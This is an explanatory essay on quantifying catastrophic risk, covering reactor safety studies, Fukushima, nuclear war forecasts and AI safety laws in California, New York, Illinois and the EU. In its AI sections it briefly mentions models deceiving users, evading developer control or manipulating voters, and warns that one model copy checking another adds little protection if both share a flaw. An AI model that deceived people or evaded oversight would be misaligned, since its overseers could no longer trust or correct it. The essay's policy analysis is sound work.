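The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that someone living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance a year of dying in a reactor accident. That figure left out a much more likely kind of accident, in which radiation kills few people or none but tens of thousands lose their homes, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Estimates of one person's risk from nuclear war leave out even more, because they measure little of what the war would do to everyone else.

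### How the Reactor Safety Study got its numbers

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, also known by its document number, WASH-1400, which took three years and cost about $4 million. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team therefore had no accidents to count, and instead calculated the chance of one from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to happen first.

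They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree supplies the probabilities for those branches by starting with the failure of a safety system and working back to causes for which data exist, such as stuck valves and operators' mistakes. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the core melts by this route once in 100,000 years. Adding up all the routes gave a core melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

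The team then estimated the harm from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. It got the following results for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980.

| Accident at any of 100 reactors | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 200 |
| People have to leave 20 square miles of land | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least 10 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 30,000 |
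| At least 100 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 1 million |

According to the study's executive summary, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite striking an American population centre and killing as many. The summary put an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million from lightning, so lightning was 2,500 times as likely as a reactor accident to kill a given person.

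The summary noted that a driver's 1-in-4,000 risk can affect personal habits, while the total of 55,000 road deaths a year is more useful for decisions about highway safety. But its main comparisons for reactors covered only deaths soon after the accident, because similar data on delayed deaths did not exist for other hazards. For a severe accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the study predicted 170 extra cancers a year among ten million exposed people, who would normally have 17,000 a year. The summary pointed out that such a small increase would be hard to detect. If it lasted thirty years, however, it would amount to about 5,000 extra cancers.

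### Why the Commission withdrew its support

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained about the summary, and in 1977 the Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978, and the Commission's chairman sent Congress a statement of the group's findings and the Commission's response (Hendrie 1979).

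Lewis's group called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They thought it did not convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were, and so could give readers too favourable an impression of reactors. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was meant to tell the public that reactors were safe. The group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated their margins of error.

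One reason was that it was hard to estimate common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safety systems. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a flood also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disabling both, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. An analyst who leaves out the flood will underestimate the risk, even with perfect data on the pumps.

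On 18 January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method of event trees and fault trees to compare two designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. From then on, anyone sent the summary also had to be sent the Lewis review. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast days later, called the decision a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy.

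Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the accident improved the study's reputation, because the study had identified important safety weaknesses that led to the accident.

The estimates of deaths may even have been too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on the electricity industry's own reviews, argued that the study's numbers were most likely pessimistic. Richard Denning, a major contributor to the study, later said that it "dramatically overestimated" the potential for early deaths. He was speaking at a meeting about safety goals after Fukushima, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2015).

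Meltdowns, on the other hand, seem to have been more frequent than the study predicted. Denning counted about 10,000 years of operation worldwide for light-water reactors, the type the study covered, and two accidents that damaged the core, or four if Fukushima's three reactors count separately. At the study's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of operation, the expected number was 0.5. Two or more independent accidents had about a 9% chance of happening at that rate, so the record suggests that the rate was too low but does not prove it. The study probably underestimated how often meltdowns happen and overestimated how deadly they are.

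### The 0.1% limits

In August 1986, after a two-year trial period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. They included two numerical limits, which a later Commission policy paper quotes. For the average person living near a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the local population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The goals were not regulations, but they influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements at existing plants.

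The Reactor Safety Study's figures give a rough size for these limits. Americans had a 1-in-1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year, and 0.1% of that is about 0.6 micromorts. The study used a normal cancer rate of 17,000 a year among ten million people, which gives a limit of 1.7 micromorts. The Commission said it chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people who lived or worked near a plant "would have no special concern" (quoted in Mubayi, 2013, *A Re-Look at the US NRC Safety Goals*).

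The second limit mentions a population but restricts only the average risk within it. Suppose two identical plants each add one micromort a year to the risk of everyone nearby, but one has 20,000 neighbours and the other has 2 million. Both plants count the same under the limit, although expected deaths are 0.02 a year at the first and 2 a year at the second. The Commission's own safety advisers objected in 1983 that this gave companies no incentive to build in remote places.

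Evacuation also makes the limits easier to meet. Analysts calculate the radiation dose after assuming that most people leave, and assuming that more leave lowers the estimated deaths. Vinod Mubayi of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the 2015 meeting that a draft of one major risk study, from about 1987, assumed 90% or 95% of people would evacuate. The result seemed rather high, and the final version assumed 99.5%.

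### What Fukushima showed about the limits

Mubayi told the same meeting that the Fukushima accident had stayed within both limits, even if one counts its harm in full instead of multiplying it by the small probability of such an accident. No one had died of acute radiation exposure, and Mubayi expected no measurable rise in cancer.

The accident's other effects were much worse. Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014), in *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, report that about 150,000 evacuees still could not go home after two years. People lost farms, fisheries, jobs and ancestral homes. Mubayi put the cost of recovery at about $76 billion, mostly for decontamination, and cited over 1,000 deaths from the stress of the evacuation, many of them among elderly people moved from hospitals and nursing homes.

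The limits fell short partly because they counted only one cause of death. If about 1,000 of 150,000 long-term evacuees died because of the move, their average risk was 1 in 150, or more than 6,000 micromorts. A measure of individual risk that included deaths from evacuation would have shown a serious danger, but it would not have shown the loss of a town whose residents all survived.

Individual risk can also help to decide who should leave. In the worst case that Bier and colleagues examined in detail, if people had to move at a first-year radiation dose of 3 rem instead of 2, 500,000 more could stay at home, but about 650 more would die of cancer. That is a risk of about 1 in 800 for each person who stays, well below the 1 in 150 for Fukushima's evacuees. The comparison isn't exact, because those who died in Japan were often frail and had to leave in a hurry, and a planned move would be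 safer. The cancer estimate also assumes that even tiny doses do some harm, which scientists dispute. But the comparison suggests that an evacuation can do more harm than the radiation it avoids.

### Proposals for a societal limit

Bier and colleagues propose counting the people who would have to leave home for at least a year. They simulated accidents at five American plants, using the weather on 24 dates at each. After a complete loss of electrical power, between 30,000 and 400,000 people would have to move from around one plant on the eastern seashore, but no more than about 70 from around an inland plant in the South. Both ranges exclude the most extreme 5% of results at each end. A limit based on this count would favour remote sites. It would also prevent a plant from meeting its cancer limit solely on the assumption of a huge evacuation.

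The simplest version would cap the expected number of people relocated per year. Another would add deaths and relocations, with a much larger weight on each death. Bier and colleagues also mention versions with catastrophe aversion, which would penalise one large relocation more than several small ones. They accept that the number of people relocated is an imperfect measure of disruption because it omits, for instance, the value that empty land might have had in the future.

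Denning and Mubayi (2017), in *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, measure disruption in money instead. They conclude that the health risk to an individual is effectively negligible even close to a plant, and compare the wider damage with that of hurricanes and other disasters. Mubayi's earlier paper shows how this comparison could produce a limit on the frequency of severe accidents. Between 1900 and 2005, five hurricanes each did more than $50 billion of damage, after adjustment for inflation and growth. The worst severe reactor accidents Mubayi considered would cost about as much. Mubayi took the rate of such hurricanes to be between 1 and 5 in 105 years, multiplied it by the Commission's 0.1%, and rounded down to get a limit of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

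That limit works for one plant, but if each of 100 plants only just met it, the country would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident every year. That is between 2% and 10% of the hurricane rate instead of 0.1%. Whoever sets a limit has to decide whether it applies to each plant or to all of them together.

Denning made the calculation for about 100 American plants and found an average accident cost of $10 million to $330 million a year, or about a dollar per American at the high end. But at the 2015 meeting Michael Corradini, a member of the panel and one of Bier's co-authors, predicted endless arguments about which disasters to use for comparison and how to count the dollars. Another member, Harold Ray, pointed out that Denning had left out Japan's decision to shut down its other reactors, which was probably the largest cost of Fukushima.

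### When avoiding nuclear power kills people

Fear of another Fukushima led to deaths that figures for the accident don't include. Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity after 2011 and replaced it mostly with coal power and imported electricity. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated how German power stations would have run without the closures. They concluded that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

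In Japan, fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and electricity became more expensive. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated, also in 2019, that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. That is more than the evacuation deaths Mubayi cited, though the cities contained only about 28% of Japan's population.

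Both estimates rely on statistical models, and nobody can identify the people who died. The German deaths would also look small in a comparison of personal risks, since 1,100 deaths a year among 83 million people is about 13 micromorts per person, but they are a large loss for a country. At Denning's value of $5 million per life, they cost $5.5 billion a year, more than sixteen times the high estimate of expected accident costs for the whole American nuclear fleet. American figures may not carry over to Germany, which is more densely populated, but Germany also closed far fewer than 100 reactors, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion of this cost comparison.

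Supporters of the closures could reply that a country may reasonably make extra sacrifices to avoid losing a region for decades. But they would need to compare that loss with the harm from coal, which also affects society as a whole. If Germany made a mistake, it was giving too much weight to one dramatic accident and too little to the steady harm from ordinary pollution.

### Nuclear war: 24 micromorts or 370?

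In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated that someone who stayed in London for the next month had a risk of 24 micromorts from a nuclear explosion. The estimate combined the forecasts of eight people, after leaving out the highest and lowest. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, followed the same steps and got about 370 micromorts.

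| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO use nuclear weapons against each other within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has failed to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| If so, a person still in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death for the month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Most of the gap comes from the second and third steps. Scoblic argued that Samotsvety's 18% implied that leaders could probably stop a nuclear war from spreading, which strategists have debated since the start of the Cold War without agreeing. Russian doctrine allows strikes on political centres such as London. Two Samotsvety forecasters replied that both sides would have strong reasons to stop before they lost their capitals. They also thought Scoblic underestimated their readers, who might leave London long before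 a nuclear war began. Scoblic accepted that people who followed such a plan would be more likely to escape. With Samotsvety's 25% in the third step, Scoblic's estimate falls to about 130 micromorts.

Samotsvety wanted to know whether people should leave London. For a person with 50 years left to live, a risk of 24 micromorts means losing about ten hours of life on average. The group advised against leaving because the lost work and trouble of a month away would outweigh that. At 370 micromorts, the average loss is almost a week. Some people might well leave for a month to avoid that, so in this case the disagreement between the experts affected the personal decision.

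A government needs the first row of the table. Samotsvety's monthly figure corresponds to about 0.8% a year. If a nuclear exchange killed ten million people on average, this would mean 80,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of diplomacy. That total doesn't depend on whether one alert Londoner has already left the city. The later steps are useful to that Londoner, but they make a danger to whole countries sound like a minor inconvenience.

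Scoblic similarly objected that measuring nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" and might lead policymakers to ignore it. Scoblic still wanted forecasts, but thought officials also needed to imagine what a war would be like. The objection seems right about how to present the numbers, but it is not a reason to distrust them. Samotsvety also had not written the forecast for policymakers.

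In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman asked whether the world can rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent war in the long term. His method resembles an event tree. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that a third of such events would lead to a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He then estimated a 10% to 50% chance for each of the next two steps, from confrontation to the use of a nuclear weapon and from that use to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year that a full-scale war starts this way.

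Over a century, the lower figure implies a 2% chance of full-scale nuclear war and the higher one about 39%. Neither figure would be high enough to make anyone move house this month. But a government deciding whether to keep thousands of warheads for another century has to consider the accumulated risk, and the higher figure would be a strong argument for changing the policy.

All these estimates depend heavily on judgement. Scoblic quotes the nuclear expert James Acton, who says the probability of nuclear use is too uncertain to estimate even to the nearest power of ten. In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) estimated a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, which is only weak evidence against the forecast.

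### Should AI have a numerical risk limit?

Some researchers want similar limits for AI. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, discusses rules that would state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a rule might bar a company from releasing a model that raises the chance of a cyberattack larger than a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

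Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because people ultimately care about the risk, but that current estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, proposes a related system in which a company turns its risk tolerance into measurable limits on what a model can do and measurable requirements for its safeguards. Nuclear regulators did something similar. According to Mubayi, American plants can show that they basically meet the cancer limit by keeping the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is easier to estimate than deaths.

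Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics, described at the start, can be used to test whether a direct limit would work. If a regulator applied the nuclear limit of about 0.6 micromorts a year, Righetti's central estimate of about 1.7 micromorts for each person in the world would be almost three times the limit. But the regulator could not tell whether the risk from AI was within the limit, because the 90% range runs from 0.15 micromorts, well below the limit, to 37, about sixty times the limit.

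Even with a precise estimate, the regulator would still face the problem of the two plants. Unlike a nuclear plant, which endangers the people around it, an epidemic could reach anyone. If 8.2 billion people each faced 0.6 micromorts a year, about 5,000 would die every year on average, even though each person's risk was within a limit that had seemed strict for a plant with 20,000 neighbours. If the limit applied to each AI model separately, ten models could each impose the maximum permitted risk. A limit for AI would therefore need to cover total expected deaths, or the chance of a large disaster, across all models.

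Much of the evidence that made fault trees useful for reactors is also missing for AI. Rasmussen's team had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and reactors changed slowly. AI developers have much less data on how often a model will deceive its users or help an attacker, and their models change quickly. Common-cause failures are a particular worry. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work, and both have the same flaw, the check adds little protection.

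The Lewis review suggests a more modest use for such estimates. Lewis's group thought the method was sound but did not trust the total, and the Commission let its staff use the method to compare designs. An AI company could likewise estimate whether a new safeguard would remove half of the routes to a disaster without knowing whether the overall chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The comparison can still be wrong if the company overlooks an important route.

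Some harms from AI are already frequent enough to limit directly. A study of several million users of the medical chatbot in the earlier example could measure its rate of fatal errors reasonably well, provided that doctors can tell which deaths its advice caused. A regulator could then cap both the rate and the total number of fatal errors. For an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over an AI system, a numerical limit set today would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated the risk.

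## Should one large disaster count for more than many separate deaths, and what do AI laws say?

A disaster that kills 1,000 people deserves more weight than 1,000 separate deaths if it also destroys something the survivors need, such as their hospitals or their government. If the deaths are the only harm, the extra weight is much harder to justify. Under AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, however, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so separate deaths don't qualify, however many there are.

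### What a disaster costs besides lives

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion by comparing hazards with the same expected deaths. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the hazard whose death toll varies less, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the opposite. In the earlier example of ten million people who each face one micromort, a catastrophe-averse person would rather have about ten separate deaths a year than a one-in-a-million annual chance that all ten million die. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between the two, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life.

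Sunstein challenged this neutrality in 2007 with three hypothetical problems, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss. The first has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200, so each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

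A single large disaster does extra harm partly because it damages institutions. Courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, and the Maldives could not fully insure themselves against sinking into the sea. The US President and Vice President avoid travelling together because one crash could kill both. Recovery also takes longer when losses come together. A region that trains 50 doctors a year can replace 50 who die in separate accidents over that year, but it would need ten years to replace 500 who die in one day.

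In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff give a different reason to look beyond the death toll. They argue that accidents are signals of future trouble. Suppose experts see a 1% chance that a new AI system has a flaw that gives it a 50% chance of causing a fatal accident each year. Without the flaw, the yearly chance is 0.1%. If the system causes a fatal accident in its first year, the chance that it has the flaw rises to about 83%, even if only one person dies.

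A small accident can therefore be as alarming a signal as a large one, so this argument doesn't support a general rule that large death tolls deserve extra weight. Most proposals at the time made the societal impact of an accident depend on N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is above 1. Slovic and colleagues rejected these proposals because they found too little justification for any formula based on N alone.

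### Why each death might count equally

A person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with 999 others. Giving extra weight to disasters can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can remove only one of two hazards. One kills 20 people a year in separate accidents, while the other has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, which is 10 expected deaths. If the regulator squares the number of deaths in each event before averaging, the separate accidents score 20 and the possible disaster scores 10,000. The regulator would remove the possible disaster, and on average ten more people would die each year than if it had removed the separate accidents.

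Sometimes it may be better for people to share the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 3-in-4 chance of all living and a 1-in-4 chance of all dying. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 either way, but flying together nearly eliminates bereavement. The argument is weaker for a town, because its people have friends and relatives elsewhere.

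Most of this disagreement disappears if analysts count damage to institutions separately from deaths. An attack that kills 200 people and closes a region's only hospital would then count for more than a plane crash that kills 200 unconnected travellers. Squaring the death toll would give both events the same extra weight, so it would underweight the attack or overweight the crash.

### Two people and a coin

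Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that anyone who prefers to spread risk equally, and judges outcomes by the number of deaths, must accept a greater chance of a large death toll.

| Arrangement | Risk to Ann | Risk to Ben | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
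| Each tosses a coin and dies on tails | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin decides whether both die | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every row has one expected death. Someone who cares about equal risks will prefer flipping a separate coin for each person to condemning Ann, but separate coins create a 25% chance that both die. A catastrophe-averse person would rather have exactly one death.

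The same holds for smaller risks. If Ann's risk of dying is p + e, Ben's is p − e, and their risks are independent, the chance that both die is (p + e)(p − e), or p² − e². Narrowing the gap between their risks makes e smaller, which raises that chance to a maximum of p² when the risks are equal. Expected deaths stay at 2p throughout.

Keeney's proof depends on the risks being independent. If a single coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, they have equal risks and cannot both die, so the conflict disappears. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) extends the analysis to dependent risks and shows when a stronger correlation between two risks makes their combination more catastrophic.

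In few real hazards does one person's death guarantee that everyone else is spared. People who rely on the same AI model are closer to the bottom row of the table, since a flaw in the model endangers all of them together. A disaster is possible even if they all face equal risk. If they used several models with unrelated flaws, each person's risk could stay the same while a mass failure became much less likely.

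### What people choose in experiments

In most experiments, people don't want regulators to give extra weight to disasters that kill a crowd at once, even though many people fear such disasters, as American travellers showed after 9/11. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

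Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. In a 1995 study of safety on the London Underground, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in one accident with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were.

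In an experiment about road accidents, Rheinberger estimated the exponent α at 0.84, which means that participants gave an accident with 100 deaths about as much weight as 48 separate deaths. Some participants said afterwards that they would hold the authorities responsible for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as bad luck. People also become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If numbing explains the participants' answers, those answers are a poor guide to what a government should do.

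Concern for fairness may explain some of the results. In one study, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to 50 islanders, leaving those 50 with a 5% risk and the rest with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. This is technically the more catastrophic option, but only slightly, since the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. The participants almost certainly chose equal doses because they were fairer, not because the death toll varied more.

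Results also vary with the study and the wording. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), by Hammerton and colleagues, tested Keeney's choice. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to giving everyone an independent 1% risk. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between a certain 400 deaths out of 600 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When the question described deaths, 78% took the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

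One exception, a 2006 study of power generation, found catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents, which are unfamiliar and beyond a person's control, as an AI disaster would be. Another, a study of 22 senior French officials, found strong aversion, though people responsible for public safety may also worry about blame. The choices in all these studies were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about what people would want if a disaster threatened a whole country.

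Many government agencies give large accidents extra weight on the grounds that the public wants it. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found no earlier evidence that lay people want this. An agency can still defend the policy by arguing that large accidents damage institutions and take a long time to recover from, but it needs evidence of those effects.

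### The slope of an F-N limit

Regulators apply the extra weight by drawing a limit line on an F-N curve, which plots how often an event kills N or more people. TU Delft gives the usual formula, in which the yearly chance of N or more deaths must not exceed C/N^α. The constant C sets the line's height, and α sets its slope on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 is neutral because an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, whereas a slope of 2 requires it to be a hundred times rarer.

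The Dutch limit for hazardous plants uses a C of 0.001 and a slope of 2. The table compares it with a neutral line that starts at the same point.

| Deaths | Neutral limit (slope 1), per year | Dutch limit (slope 2), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

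A plant that would kill one person once in 1,000 years just meets the Dutch limit, but one that would kill 100 people once in 5 million years exceeds it, even though it would cause one-fiftieth as many deaths on average. The steeper slope is justified only if 100 deaths in one accident do much more damage than 100 separate deaths. Dutch authorities treat the limit as a reference point. They may approve a plant above it if they give reasons, and they must also justify accepting one below it.

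A Dutch advisory committee proposed another approach for the country as a whole, which adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. For the ten million people at one micromort each, expected deaths are 10 whether the deaths are independent or one event would kill everybody. Because the standard deviation is much larger in the second case, the result rises from about 20 to about 30,000.

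Britain's HSE uses a single point as its benchmark. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch line at 50 deaths is once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter, although the two serve different purposes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE encourages companies to take affordable measures voluntarily and make larger improvements when old plants need replacing.

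### Fifty people and a single incident

The number 50 also appears in American AI laws. California's SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and single-incident condition, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. So does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical. California's law is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

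The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. In the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
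- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to also require independent safety audits. The definition will therefore determine much of what auditors look for.

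Legislators considered broader wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of SB 53 that set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but allowed them to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halved the threshold but dropped the words that might have covered a series of connected harms. New York made a similar change. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the state's amended law specifies a single incident.

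Unlike an F-N limit, these thresholds give a number of victims without a frequency. A company that estimates a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of 60 deaths has to judge for itself whether that risk is "material". The definition also has no higher threshold above 50 deaths. An incident with 51 deaths and one that kills half of humanity both qualify as catastrophic, and the company has to decide how much more effort to spend on preventing the larger one.

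One part of the Illinois law applies to much smaller harms. A developer must report even a single death or injury within 72 hours, as a "critical safety incident", if it results from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's internal parameters. This fits Slovic's point about signals, since one death from a model that escaped control could signal something much worse.

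### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no casualty threshold. Its "high-risk" category covers particular uses of AI, mostly ones that could damage a person's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. A few high-risk uses, such as controlling critical infrastructure or influencing elections, endanger a population more than a particular person.

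"Systemic risk" in the same Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model's wide reach can be part of the reason for concern, so the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, which can include the death of one person.

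The European definition is harder to apply because it is broader. A company can more easily check whether a scenario involves 50 victims than whether it would seriously affect society as a whole. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models helps by naming four risks that companies that follow it must always examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All but manipulation, which can harm a society without killing anyone, closely match the American list.

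American states have mostly addressed harms to individuals through other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

### Three cases

Applying the definitions to three invented cases shows how much depends on the form of the harm.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois safety laws | EU AI Act |
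|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 200 people | Covered if the AI's conduct is on the list | Covered as a systemic risk |
| 200 separate deaths linked to a chatbot | Not covered | Probably covered if the model is in the systemic-risk group |
| Slow loss of democratic control | Not covered | Partly covered |

The attack easily passes the threshold of 50, but whether the laws apply also depends on the method. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent, all three state laws would apply. If it helped the same attacker plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, they probably would not, even with the same death toll, because conventional bombs are not among the listed weapons and a person was in charge. Criminal law would still apply to the attacker, but it would do little to make the AI company prepare for such attacks.

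The chatbot deaths don't meet the single-incident test. A lawyer might argue that they were one incident because one faulty software update caused them all, but bad medical advice or a harmful conversation about suicide would still not normally match the listed conduct. With 100 million users, 200 deaths a year would be a risk of only two micromorts per user per year, but a regulator should still take the total seriously.

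Other laws fill part of this gap. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes state bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment as well as frontier models. California and New York now require operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy. In Europe, a chatbot sold as a medical device can fall into the high-risk category.

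Bereaved families can also sue, but lawsuits work poorly when a product adds a little to an existing risk. Suppose 1,000 users would have died by suicide anyway and a chatbot raises the number to 1,200. The chatbot has caused 200 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 1,200 is 1 in 6. A civil court usually requires a family to show that the product more likely than not caused the death, so without further evidence, such as the conversations, all 1,200 families could lose. A regulator could act on the total without identifying which deaths the chatbot caused.

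The American definition cannot apply to the slow loss of democratic control, which involves no incident and perhaps no deaths or damaged property. The EU's phrase about society as a whole could cover a model that manipulates voters on a large scale, and AI systems meant to influence elections are on the high-risk list. But if governments gradually stop depending on their citizens because thousands of firms have each lawfully replaced workers with AI, perhaps no single model or use would create a risk serious enough to qualify. Lund's analysis for Sweden's trade agency identified the same weakness in the EU's rules.

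Some narrower laws protect parts of democratic life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. New York has passed rules on disclosing synthetic media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These rules can expose a faked video of a candidate, but they don't address a government's dependence on AI companies for most of its tax revenue.

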